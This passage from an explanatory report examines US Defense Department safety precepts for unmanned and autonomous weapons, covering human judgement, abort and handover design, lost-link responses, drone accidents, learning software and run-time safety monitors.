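The bill is no clearer than the directive on the central phrase. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the text doesn't describe what the required human judgement would look like. The testing provision could also be hard to carry out, because the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

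Most of the language came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. A separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have gone further by banning AI from nuclear weapons targeting, but the committee did not include it. The committee's provisions are not binding unless they pass both chambers of Congress and become law.

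### What counts as an autonomous weapon

These policies depend on how an autonomous weapon is defined, and analysts disagree about whether the Pentagon's definition still works. It depends on what the weapon does and whether a person intervenes, so a fairly simple machine can qualify. By contrast, according to Air University's *So, Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the British defence ministry's 2011 definition required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction" and accepted that its individual actions might be unpredictable.

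The supervised gun and the searching drone are both autonomous under the American definition, but not under the 2011 British one, because neither understands a commander's intent. A government using the British definition could promise never to build autonomous weapons and still build both. The Air University article calls the American definition more realistic, though not very specific.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the White House ordered the update, argues that officials apply the American definition too narrowly. They look only at the drone or munition, but software elsewhere may combine the sensor data, choose the target and assign a drone to attack it. The drone could look like an ordinary remotely operated weapon even though its pilot was only carrying out the software's choice. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent, whether inside a munition or directing one, that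 can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator.

This is a problem for OSP-8, because the consent of a pilot who presses the button but cannot check the software's choice meets the first branch of the rule and adds almost nothing to safety. However, CSIS's paper also describes the new scope more loosely, as any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction. That would include much intelligence and planning software that only gives information to people. The narrower version is more useful, especially if reviewers also ask how often people reject the software's recommendations and what evidence they have for doing so.

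*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours an update over a complete rewrite. An earlier CSIS analysis also found no need for a broad rewrite, but noted that the 2012 directive contained outdated job titles and that the Pentagon had begun to use terms, such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems", that no policy defined. Updating the terms would be worthwhile, but it would not settle how specific a person's approval has to be, which is the main uncertainty in OSP-8.

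### How specific must human approval be?

Governments disagree in the same way internationally. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade at UN meetings on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The US engineers who revised the safety precepts followed these talks, and Fornoff's slides list coordinating with the State Department on the talks as one of the revision's objectives.

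By early 2023, dozens of countries had expressed interest in a new treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without "meaningful human control", and would regulate the rest to ensure that humans keep that control.

"Meaningful" is about as vague as "appropriate", but a ban on targeting people would be easier to apply. An inspector could check whether the targets a weapon's software recognises include people. The ban would allow the supervised gun, since it attacks missiles. It would also allow the searching drone if it recognised only vehicles, even though most vehicles have people in them.

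People who want human control over each use of force argue that no list of criteria can anticipate everything that matters. A soldier may surrender, an ambulance may stop beside a tank, or a family may take shelter in an abandoned military truck. Someone watching at the time might notice these things, but criteria written two hours earlier cover only what their author thought of. Gillibrand made a moral argument for human control, telling NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

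Those who accept judgement made in advance reply that armies have always fired weapons they couldn't recall. An artillery crew shelling a crossroads doesn't see who is there when the shells land. A drone that attacks only what it recognises as a tank could spare civilians whom the shells might hit. They also point to Ukraine, where electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted weapons, according to War on the Rocks. If the law required a person to approve every attack over a live link, an enemy could defeat the weapon by jamming the link. A defender facing several missiles at once may not have time to approve each shot even when the link works.

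The comparison with artillery is fair only if the drone replaces artillery. If it replaces a missile whose operator can see the target, the army has given up a human check. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let weapons attack without contact with an operator, but that is not evidence that the weapons will choose targets well, and jamming also prevents the operator from correcting them.

Whether earlier judgement is enough therefore depends on how much could change before the attack and how well the criteria would detect the change. Criteria can work well for an incoming missile, or for a warship's radar in an area without civilian shipping, because few harmless things resemble these targets. They work badly for people, because a sensor can easily misread the behaviour and context that show whether someone is surrendering, wounded or a civilian. DSP-14 partly reflects this difference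 by requiring an operator to make the final decision when an algorithm recommends a human target. It doesn't similarly distinguish a warship at sea from a truck in a town, so the operator who sets the criteria has to make that distinction.

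## Override, abort, handover and lost communications

An operator who approved an attack two hours ago may since have learned something that changes the decision, but can act on it only if they can still communicate with the weapon. The operator should be able to take control of the vehicle (OSP-9) and abort its mission (OSP-10). OSP-12 keeps one operator in control while a vehicle passes from one controller to another, and OSP-7 lets the operator choose alternative destinations in case the vehicle can't return. All four usually depend on a radio link, so designers also have to decide what the vehicle will do without one.

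### Taking control and aborting

An operator steering a vehicle manually needs current video or other sensor data and a link that carries a steady stream of commands. An abort can be a single short message, which may get through when the link is too poor for steering. In 2021 the Department of Defense treated manual control and abort as separate functions. Operators take manual control when the vehicle is damaged, malfunctioning or no longer secure, and they abort to end what it is doing.

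"Abort" covers very different actions. Under OSP-10, the vehicle might disable itself, make its munitions permanently harmless or self-destruct. Under DSP-8, the design rule on aborting, a drone might simply leave its flight pattern because another aircraft has appeared. The operator needs to know beforehand which action will happen, since blowing up a vehicle beside friendly troops could be worse than the original fault. Under DSP-8, designers should therefore identify the functions that an abort can stop and test the change to a safe state.

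More people may need to stop a vehicle than to steer it. For test ranges, the Department of Defense suggests that several operators might be able to order a ceasefire. But DSP-2 requires the vehicle to obey only its control entity, so on a strict reading the vehicle would reject a range officer's order to stop. The abort function therefore needs its own list of authorised senders.

PSP-5 and DSP-2 can also conflict when the vehicle rejects a command. PSP-5 makes the programme office responsible for ensuring that the vehicle never overrides human control or a request to regain it. Under DSP-2, the vehicle rejects invalid commands, and since 2021 a command can be invalid because it breaks a preset rule. A vehicle with a rule against driving off cliffs would reject a command to do so, overriding its operator. The two precepts are compatible if the operator stays in control after the rejection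 and an authorised person can lift the rule when, for example, the map is wrong.

### How far a vehicle travels before an abort works

An abort takes effect only after the operator has seen the problem and reacted, and the command has reached the vehicle. In that time the vehicle travels:

distance = speed × (link delay + reaction time)

At 20 metres per second, with a total link delay of 1.5 seconds and a reaction time of 2 seconds, an unmanned vehicle travels 20 × 3.5 = 70 metres before the operator's command reaches it. This assumes that the 1.5 seconds covers both the video's journey to the operator and the command's journey back. If each takes 1.5 seconds, the distance is 100 metres. A ground vehicle that then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs another 40 metres to stop, for a total of 110 metres in the first case.

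The same delay applies to weapons. A gun that fires ten rounds a second would fire 35 rounds before the abort reached it.

An operator's abort therefore can't protect somebody who steps out 30 metres ahead of this vehicle. Protecting that person would take sensors and brakes that work without the operator, and at this speed even those would need more than 30 metres. In 2007 the Department of Defense gave the example of a remotely flown drone that collides with something because it responds too late to a correct command to turn hard right.

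Protection against accidental aborts adds to the delay. DSP-15, the rule on common controls, gives the example of an abort switch that requires two separate actions in a fixed order. If the second action takes half a second, the vehicle travels another 10 metres. That delay is reasonable on an aircraft, where an accidental engine shutdown could cause a crash, but harder to justify on a slow ground robot, which an accidental stop will usually not harm. DSP-15 also recommends putting the switch in the same place on every control station, so that operators don't have to search for it.

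### Why the abort needs its own path

A robot's navigation software may also read its incoming messages. If that software freezes while the robot is driving towards a crowd, an abort command reaches the radio but not the brakes, even if the operator sends it from a dedicated button. OSP-10 therefore keeps the abort function separate from the AI software. For example, a simple circuit could take the command directly from the receiver and apply the brakes.

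The Department of Defense adds that the abort command may need a separate pathway to avoid a common-cause failure. This could be a second radio with its own frequency, antenna and battery. As with the separate arm and fire messages, the benefit depends on how much the two paths share. A second radio helps if the first one breaks, but not if an enemy jams both frequencies.

A separate abort path also gives an attacker another target, because anyone who can forge the command can stop a whole fleet. The abort circuit should be simple enough to test fully, but it still has to check who sent the command and whether the command is a recording of an old one. DSP-2 has a related weakness because it allows a vehicle to go into a fail-safe condition after receiving an invalid command, so an enemy could stop the vehicle by sending invalid commands. DSP-2 also allows the vehicle to do nothing. In most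 cases it would be safer for the vehicle to ignore the command and alert the operator.

The Department of Defense's 2007 guide describes early drone tests in which range safety staff required a separate means of cutting the propulsion and opening a parachute. The programme removed both after testing verified the drone's safe operating limits and safety features. This reduced weight and complexity, but range tests can't show how the remaining controls will behave after battle damage.

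### "Appropriate and feasible"

OSP-9 and OSP-10 apply only where taking control or aborting is "appropriate and feasible". The word "feasible" allows for physical limits. A submarine may be out of radio contact for hours, and a munition one second from its target will hit before a command delayed by 3.5 seconds can stop it.

The Department of Defense doesn't specify who decides what is "appropriate". A commander might reasonably decide against taking over a vehicle because its sensors detect more than the operator can see. A manufacturer might decide that an abort function is inappropriate because a second radio is expensive. The programme could then leave the function out and still record that it had followed OSP-10.

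The design rule, DSP-8, is stricter. It calls for an abort function that puts the system into a safe state, and the rule itself has no qualifier. The best way to combine the rules is to require the function on every vehicle and apply the other rule's qualifier only when the function can't work. A programme could make this testable by stating, for each phase of a mission, whether an abort is possible, how long it takes and what the vehicle does if the command never arrives.

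### A handover, message by message

Operators may hand over a vehicle when it is going out of range, they have too much work or their position is under attack. Under OSP-12, the losing operator keeps control until the gaining controller confirms that it has all the data it needs, then tells the gaining controller to take control. The table adds the vehicle's part in this exchange, which the Department of Defense doesn't describe, for two stations, A and B.

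| Message | Who has control once it arrives | What happens if it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A asks B to take the vehicle, and B agrees. | A | A keeps control. |
| 2. A sends B the vehicle's identity, position, fuel, faults, weapon state and lost-link plan. | A | A keeps control. |
| 3. B confirms that it has everything. | A | A keeps control and asks again. |
| 4. A tells B to take control. | A, until the vehicle accepts B | Nobody has control if A let go when it sent the message. |
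| 5. B asks the vehicle to accept its commands. | B, if the vehicle accepts | The vehicle still obeys A. |
| 6. The vehicle tells both stations that it now obeys B. | B | A may keep steering, or B may not know that it should start. |

The danger lies in losing one of the last three messages. If A stops steering as soon as it sends message 4 and the message is lost, B is still waiting and the vehicle has no controller. If A instead waits for confirmation that B has taken over and that confirmation is lost, both stations may send commands. Adding another confirmation doesn't solve this, because that message can be lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no exchange over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

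In a better design, the vehicle accepts commands from only one station at a time and numbers each transfer of control. If A had control under number 17 and B takes over under number 18, the vehicle rejects any later command marked 17 and reports the rejection, so A's operator quickly learns that the handover has happened. If B sends nothing for a few seconds, the vehicle can offer control back to A or start its lost-link plan. The vehicle may still travel a hundred metres with nobody steering, so operators should hand over when the route ahead is clear and the weapon is unarmed.

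OSP-12 also does not require anyone to check that the new console's controls match the vehicle's current settings, although the gaining operator confirms receiving the vehicle's data. If the new console's throttle lever is at idle, the vehicle's throttle may drop to idle as soon as control passes.

The handover between crews was critical in the loss of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large US drone that can carry missiles, in November 2015. According to the US Air Force, the drone's starter-generator failed about 80 minutes into a surveillance flight, and the crew asked a nearby team to take over and land it. The drone stalled as soon as the second team took control. The original crew took it back, but all three flight control assemblies had failed and it crashed.

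### One station takes over another's robot

Control of a vehicle can pass to another station without a handover, as happened in a 2007 test when one ground robot's control station took over another robot. The Department of Defense blamed ineffective validation of the authorised controller. The second robot apparently did not check the new station adequately before accepting it.

Encryption alone might not have prevented this, because both stations were friendly and could have held valid keys. The robot also needed a way to determine which station was in charge of it at that moment. PSP-8 covers this broader problem by calling for control that is both authorised and secure. Its examples include an enemy taking over an unmanned boat to ram its host ship, and an enemy using a boat's video feed to give the crew false information about threats.

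However, if a vehicle never accepts a new station without its current controller's agreement, no other station can take over when a shell destroys the first. OSP-12 acknowledges that a faulty station may be unable to transfer control, and that another operator may have to take it. This emergency takeover is technically the same act as the one in the 2007 test, except that it is authorised. A commander should therefore name the backup station in advance, and the vehicle should accept it only under set conditions, such as a long silence from the first station.

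Two stations can also interfere with each other without either one logging in to the wrong vehicle. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021) describes a Reaper that was rolling along a runway in Kuwait on 24 September 2020 when another crew tried to launch a different Reaper on the same radio frequency. The landing aircraft lost its uplink, veered left out of control and ran off the runway, suffering catastrophic damage. Checking who may command an aircraft doesn't help if the authorised crew's commands can't reach it. The two units needed to coordinate their frequencies.

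### What a vehicle does when the link fails

A vehicle first has to detect that it has lost communications. Typically the station sends a regular signal, and the vehicle starts a timer when the signal stops. Under DSP-7, the vehicle should go into a safe state after a preset time, and the console should notify the operator immediately. If the time-out is too short, the vehicle will interrupt its mission whenever a hill blocks the signal. If it is too long, the vehicle will travel too far unsupervised. At 20 metres a second, it covers 200 metres during a ten-second time-out.

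A link can also fail in only one direction. If the return link fails, the operator loses video and status reports, but the vehicle still receives the station's signal and so does not start its timer. The operator may then have to stop transmitting on purpose to trigger the vehicle's lost-link plan.

Under DSP-11, the vehicle should then move to a preconfigured safe state. The table compares the main options.

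| Response | Where it can work | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Brief interruptions, or a planned silence under water | Anywhere the situation may have changed |
| Stop | A ground robot on level, empty ground | On a slope, a road or a railway crossing, and for an aeroplane in flight |
| Return | A clear route with enough fuel | Where people have moved on to the route, or where the vehicle would arrive armed |
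| Loiter | Clear airspace during a short outage | When fuel is low or other aircraft are waiting at the same place |
| Land | An empty site that the crew has checked | Among people, or where the enemy could capture the vehicle |
| Self-disable | Over the sea or a closed test range | Over people, or where it leaves unexploded munitions |

PSP-8 gives the example of a ground vehicle that loses its link and rolls down a slope into people or other vehicles. Stopping a ground vehicle therefore has to include holding the brakes on, because cutting the motor may set it moving, as happened when the SWORDS robot slid down a hill during testing. The Department of Defense describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat went into its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch could have ended this sooner.

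Stopping the engine is usually worse in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Failure Doomed Predator* reports that an electrical fault cut all communications with a Predator, an older and smaller armed drone than the Reaper, near Joint Base Balad in Iraq. The aircraft began its flight termination routine, shut down its engine and entered an unrecoverable spin. The routine may have kept the aircraft from wandering into other traffic, but it guaranteed a crash at a place nobody had chosen at the time.

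The right response to a lost link can change within seconds, so the plan has to depend on the phase of flight. A plan that suits an aircraft at 5,000 metres may be a bad one on the runway. When a Reaper lost its uplink at touchdown in August 2023, it automatically began climbing for another landing attempt. According to the US Air Force, the pilot did not carry out the go-around procedure, the sensor operator did not verify the throttle and pitch settings, and the aircraft stalled. In the Kuwait accident, the built-in lost-link procedure also acted during the landing, affecting the engine while the aircraft was rolling down the runway.

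In 2007 the Department of Defense asked for a "pre-determined and expected" state after a lost link, whereas DSP-11 now calls for a "safe" one. The older wording is more realistic, because designers can't guarantee that any response will be safe everywhere, but they can make it predictable. People nearby will then know where the vehicle will go and can keep clear.

Predictable responses can still conflict. Demmick cited the mid-air collision at Überlingen, Germany, in which both aircraft descended to avoid each other. Likewise, five drones cut off by jamming could collide if each correctly followed its plan to fly to the same waiting point at the same height. Giving each drone its own height would prevent this. Demmick also wanted guidance on what a system should do if its first response fails, and DSP-10 now recommends more than one preset response.

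### Choosing another place to land

Returning home works only if the vehicle can get there. Suppose a drone flies at 150 km/h, has fuel for two hours and is 200 km from base. In calm air it needs 80 minutes to get home. Against a headwind of 50 km/h it needs two hours and arrives with no reserve. Against the same headwind, it could reach a landing strip 80 km away in 48 minutes.

OSP-7 lets the operator set alternative landing sites before or during the mission, as well as areas where the vehicle can destroy itself or make its weapons harmless. The operator can add or change these only while the link works, so an operator who sees fuel running low or fighting near the planned landing site should update the plan straight away.

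An alternative landing site also needs people who are ready to recover the aircraft. In one Reaper accident, the US Air Force found that a failed starter-generator had left the aircraft on battery power. The battery ran too low for an emergency crew to land it safely, and the aircraft was lost in nearby mountains. The emergency crew had been slow to load the right software version, and nobody had set the landing gear for recovery before switching off the satellite link. Both failures contributed substantially to the loss.

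DSP-12 adds requirements for recovery itself. The process should work for a damaged vehicle, protect people and equipment at the site, and keep turrets and other moving parts still. These requirements matter more at an alternative site, where the staff may never have handled that type of vehicle.

### Armed drones that lost their links

In the best-known case, operators lost control of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan at about 5:30 a.m. on 13 September 2009. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area in the north (US Air Forces Central, *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan*, 2009). It hit a mountainside, with no reported civilian injuries or damage.

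Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010) later summarised a New York Times account, based on leaked Pentagon documents, that changed part of this story. In that account, the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and its operators in the United States had repeatedly failed to regain control. An F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder missile that destroyed the drone's engine. The operator then regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the drone into the mountain.

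If that account is right, the fighter aborted the flight when the operator could not do so by radio, and the restored link let the operator choose where the drone crashed. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said commanders gave the order only after exhausting every option for regaining control. This backup worked because a fighter was available and the drone was over remote country, so it would not be available for dozens of small drones over a town.

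None of these accounts explains why the link failed or why the Reaper did not turn back by itself. Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, reported at the time that the Air Force did not know the cause and would investigate. The case is good evidence that a lost-link plan can fail to keep an armed aircraft where it should be, but it doesn't show which safeguard failed.

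Another armed drone, a Predator carrying one Hellfire missile, lost its return link on 20 April 2009, and the crew could not restore it. Air Combat Command reported that searchers recovered the wreckage the next day, downwind of the aircraft's last reported position. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-1B T/N 06-3174, Jalabad, Afghanistan* describes a similar loss on 10 July 2011, also with one Hellfire aboard. The Air Force only presumed that this aircraft had crashed.

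The Washington Post's *Over Afghanistan, drones that vanished without a trace* counted four Predators that took off with Hellfire missiles, lost their satellite links and were never found, leaving the missiles' locations unknown. Their transponders, which report an aircraft's position, also stopped working. That suggests a failure affecting more than the satellite link, such as a loss of electrical power, which would also prevent an aircraft from following its lost-link plan. The Post's wider investigation covered more than 400 major accidents involving large US military drones between 2001 and 2013, so these four were about 1% of them.

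### Supervising several vehicles and resuming control

An operator watching several vehicles may be slow to notice that one of them needs an abort. In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense sets no maximum number of vehicles for one person. It asks designers to reduce the operator's tasks, put the critical ones first, and have the system detect when a controller's performance is getting worse. AI may help with critical tasks if it doesn't affect safety functions. That condition is hard to meet if the AI decides which vehicle the operator looks at first.

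The more vehicles an operator supervises, the more likely the operator is to be busy with another vehicle when one develops a fault. Suppose each vehicle needs 20 seconds of attention every five minutes, and these demands never overlap. With five vehicles, four of them occupy the operator for 80 seconds in every 300. If the fifth develops a fault at a random moment, there is a 27% chance that the operator is dealing with another vehicle. With ten vehicles, the chance is 60%.

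Faults that affect several vehicles at once are worse than isolated ones. If jamming affects all five vehicles and each needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention, the last one waits 80 seconds. At 20 metres a second, it travels 1.6 km in that time. An operator who copes comfortably with the average workload may therefore be unable to handle a shared fault, so each vehicle needs a lost-link plan that works without the operator.

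Taking over a vehicle after a quiet period is a separate problem. On 4 September 2017 a Predator had been flying for about 16 hours when a new crew lost both its video and its command link within a minute of sitting down, according to Airforce Technology, leaving the crew almost no time to learn the aircraft's condition. The US Air Force investigation could not establish why the link failed or why it could not be restored. It found too little evidence to identify any contributing factor, so the change of crew may have had nothing to do with the loss.

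The August 2023 stall is stronger evidence, because investigators did find that the crew had failed to check what the aircraft was doing after it acted by itself. One accident can't show how often this happens. A programme could find out by leaving trained operators with nothing to do for an hour, causing a fault without warning, and measuring how long they take to respond correctly. The two-second reaction time in the earlier example applies to an operator who is already watching the right screen. If the operator needs ten seconds to work out which vehicle is in trouble and what it is doing, the distance travelled before the abort takes effect rises from 70 metres to 230.

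## Software that learns or behaves unpredictably

An operator taking over a vehicle in trouble has to work out whether its last movement came from a human command or from its own software. Under OSP-6, the operator should know in every phase of the mission when the vehicle is using autonomous behaviours. Under OSP-11, the operator should be able to switch learning off, so that the vehicle's behaviour doesn't change partway through a mission.

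### Knowing when the software is deciding

OSP-6 is partly meant to stop operators from starting a hazardous function by accident. The Department of Defense wants the controls for AI functions, such as searching for and identifying targets, to be separate and clearly different from other controls. It also wants crews to start AI functions only when they are needed for the mission.

To make operators aware, the Department suggests labels on the controller, diagrams in the technical manual, or training. These explain what a control does, but they don't show what the vehicle is doing at the moment. If a robot's software steers left around a ditch while the operator is pushing the stick to the right, an operator who doesn't know that the software has taken over may think the steering has failed and abort the mission. A light that comes on whenever the software is steering would prevent this.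 The 2018 draft in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* came closer to requiring such a light, because it required the system to provide the awareness. Under the 2021 wording, a programme could claim to comply by including a page in a manual.

The rule covers AI and "unpredictable, nondeterministic" functions. Software is nondeterministic if it can give different answers when the same scenario runs twice. Much AI is unpredictable without being nondeterministic. After its training ends, an image recogniser normally gives the same answer for identical pictures. But a camera hardly ever takes the same picture twice, and a slight change in the light can change the answer in a way nobody foresaw.

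### Why learning undoes testing

A test is evidence about one version of a program. Suppose a robot's navigation software completes 1,000 independent test drives without hitting anything. Engineers can then be 95% confident that it would have a collision in fewer than 0.3% of drives under the same conditions. If the software rewrites its own decision rules on the next drive, the engineers no longer have test results for the version in use, though it may be better than the old one.

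Identical machines become different when they learn separately. If ten robots each learn on a different route, they become, in effect, ten different designs, and an operator who knows one can't assume that another will behave the same way.

The design rule on learned behaviour, DSP-13, lets a vehicle learn but holds back what it has learned. For a patrol robot, the process could work like this:

1. Engineers validate version A of the decision software and install it.
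2. On patrol, the robot gathers data and may work out a new version, B. It stores B and keeps driving with A.
3. After the patrol, engineers examine what has changed and test B as thoroughly as they tested A.
4. If B passes, they install it on every robot of that type, so that the fleet stays uniform.

Software can also learn without controlling anything. In one of the Department's examples, sensors on a crewed vehicle gather data for a pedestrian detector that a future robot will use.

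What counts as learning is less clear. The Department's glossary defines learning mode as one in which the system modifies its "knowledge base or decision logic". But elsewhere the Department lets a vehicle with learning switched off keep updating the data it uses to choose its behaviour. A robot that adds a new crater to its map has changed its knowledge base, and a rule against that would prevent it from avoiding the crater. It makes more sense to let the robot collect new facts but forbid it to change the rules it uses to act on them.

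The Department also contradicts itself on whether a vehicle may ever act on untested learning. In one passage, the vehicle "must not be able to" do so until someone has validated the new behaviour. In another, learning may stay on during a mission if its value justifies the risk of using unvalidated logic. DSP-13 offers a way to reconcile the two, because it restricts only behaviour that could affect safety functions and recommends keeping learned behaviour within limits already known to be safe. A vehicle could then learn which approved road is quickest, but not how close it may drive to people.

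The 2018 draft of OSP-11 told operators to switch learning on or off during missions to avoid unsafe conditions. The 2021 rule only gives them the ability to do so. This is an improvement, since an operator watching a screen has little basis for judging when learning has become dangerous. Keeping learning off by default would be safer still.

### How much analysis the software needs

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) grades software by how much control it has over hazardous hardware. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe this method as unique to the standard. The standard combines five software control categories with its four grades of severity to give a criticality index.

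| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls the hardware, with no chance of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls it, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: a control entity must complete each command, and there are several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
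| 4. Influential: informs the operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and also test it in depth for safety. At index 2 it can leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing further. A programme that skips the work at index 1 must record a High risk, which it then has to fix or have someone formally accept. The risk is Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4.

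If navigation software could drive a ground robot over a soldier, the worst outcome is Catastrophic. If nothing can stop the robot in time, the software is in category 1 with an index of 1. Adding an independent braking system that has time to work moves the software to category 2, but its index is still 1, so the robot is safer but all the required analysis remains. The software could reach index 2 only if something else had to complete each of its commands and the robot also had several independent safeguards.

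### Where the method falls short

In 2021 the Department of Defense judged these tasks, together with testing, enough for the time being, but expected them to become insufficient as the software behind autonomous functions grew larger and more complex. If engineers can't complete the tasks, they may be unable to certify the system.

Code analysis reveals little about how a neural network will behave. The program that runs the network mostly does repetitive arithmetic, and the network's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers adjusted during training. An engineer could check every line of code without finding out whether the network recognises a soldier lying down. Analysing the requirements is no easier, because a function learned from examples may have no detailed specification to check it against.

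Testing can't cover every situation the software might face. Even if only 30 features of a scene matter, and each is either present or absent, there are more than a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to test at one per second. The Department also warns that testers may not know about a bias in the training and so may not test for it. If all the training and test pictures come from the same desert, for example, good results reveal little about how the software will perform in a forest.

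A chart in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* labelled machine learning "Non-Verifiable", while the 2021 version labels AI "Partially Verifiable". The standard itself still had no guidance on AI in October 2023, according to *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023). Green quoted the cover letter of a draft revision from January 2021, which called the existing guidance "woefully lacking". The draft's criticality index for AI was unfinished. Green also summarised a proposal by the Navy engineer Bruce Nagy for 14 AI-specific analysis tasks, which developers would apply according to how much confidence they needed.

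SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a US systems engineering research centre, recommends that testers search deliberately for failures. A search program might vary the light, the speed and the position of a pedestrian until the vehicle makes a mistake. This should find faults that ordinary test drives miss, but a search that finds no faults doesn't prove that there are none, so the vehicle also needs protection against mistakes that testing has not found.

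### A simple check on complex software

The Department of Defense's solution is the deterministic checkpoint, where a person or a simple program reviews the complex software's plan. The checkpoint gives the software a task, compares the resulting plan with fixed limits and authorises it only if it stays within them. If the function needs human approval, the checkpoint sends the plan and the comparison results to the operator. It can also check that the software is making decisions quickly enough for the task.

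The Department cites, as an example, the 2017 edition of F3269, a civilian aviation standard. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It describes run-time assurance, an alternative to proving during development that a complex function is safe. A safety monitor tracks the function, or its effect on the aircraft, during operation. If it detects a malfunction or a move towards an unsafe state, it disconnects the function and starts a recovery function.

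The complex function can even be a human. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of automatic ground collision avoidance, in which a pilot flies the aircraft and a fairly simple system with no machine learning takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

The 2021 guide mentions rollover checks on ground vehicles, which are easy to work through with invented numbers. Suppose a robot's wheels are 1.2 metres apart and its centre of gravity is 0.8 metres above the ground. On level ground, if its tyres grip, it tips over when its sideways acceleration exceeds:

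gravity × track width ÷ (2 × height of centre of gravity) = 9.8 × 1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 7.35 m/s²

The engineers leave a margin and set the limit at 4 m/s². The check then works as follows:

1. The navigation software plans to take a bend with a radius of 10 metres at 8 metres per second.
2. The monitor squares the speed and divides by the radius, which gives a sideways acceleration of 6.4 m/s².
3. This is over the limit, so the monitor rejects the plan and disconnects the navigation software from the throttle and steering.
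4. The recovery function, which engineers have tested thoroughly, slows the robot to 6 metres per second. The acceleration in the bend will now be 3.6 m/s².
5. The console shows the operator that the recovery function is in control. The navigation software gets control back only when it produces a plan within the limit.

At a braking rate of 3 m/s², the robot needs 4.7 metres to slow down. If the check takes a quarter of a second, the robot travels another 2 metres, so the monitor needs to receive the plan about 7 metres before the bend. A monitor that only measured actual sideways acceleration would react when the robot was already turning.

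The monitor also has to be independent of the software it watches. DSP-9, the design rule on separating software, gives the example of running the stability check on a different processor from the navigation software. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that the monitor needs trusted inputs and stronger evidence of its reliability than the complex function has. If designers put the monitor inside the complex function, they either lose that extra assurance or have to prove the whole function to the monitor's level.

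Run-time assurance is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's standard, MIL-STD-882E. F3269 offers it as a substitute for proving the complex function safe, but under MIL-STD-882E, software with a possible Catastrophic outcome stays at software criticality index 1 if the monitor only has time to intervene. Software control category 3 is easier to justify if a checkpoint must approve every plan and there are other independent safeguards. Even then, the programme must still analyse the software's design.

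### Choosing the limit and the recovery

A lower limit isn't always better. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how a very conservative monitor trades efficiency for safety by handing over to the recovery function too readily. With a limit of 2 m/s², the robot would have to take the same bend at less than 4.5 metres per second, which might expose it to enemy fire. Crews may also override a check they expect to interrupt them needlessly, as the Watchkeeper crew did before the 2014 crash.

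A simple recovery action can be less safe than a more complex one. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) compared two responses to a drone failure over a populated area: opening a parachute immediately, and using onboard sensors to find a safe landing area. Searching for a landing area appeared much safer, but it relied on learned software, so the recovery function needed its own monitors.

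### What the limits cannot catch

A monitor can enforce only the limits it has. Like the simple program that controls a firing circuit, it would let a robot attack an ambulance that the robot had mistaken for an enemy truck if the place, the time and the gun's direction were permitted.

A faulty sensor can also defeat the monitor. Suppose a robot's gun must never fire on bearings between 80 and 120 degrees, where a friendly post stands. The turret's position sensor slips and reads 75 degrees when the gun is pointing at 100. If the aiming software and the monitor both use that sensor, both will treat the shot as allowed. A mechanical stop would still keep the gun from turning towards the post, and a second sensor of a different type could reveal the error.

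The limits themselves may be wrong. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) points out that systems often fail because their requirements were incomplete, even though the software works as specified. The rollover limit of 4 m/s² assumes level ground. On a 15-degree side slope, with the outer wheels downhill, the same robot tips at about 3.9 m/s², which is below the limit, so the monitor does nothing. The Department of Defense describes a system that used the wrong no-fire area and shot into its own structure. In another of its examples, a defensive weapon opened fire and hit a friendly weapon that had just launched, because the no-fire area didn't allow for the launch.

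Some dangers are hard to express as fixed limits. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents a monitor, developed for crewed aircraft, that learns from simulated flights to estimate short-term risk and warns test pilots when to abandon a manoeuvre. A similar monitor might help drone operators, but its warnings would be reliable only if real flights resembled the simulated ones. It would be better used to supplement fixed limits than to replace them.

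### Two tests from 2026

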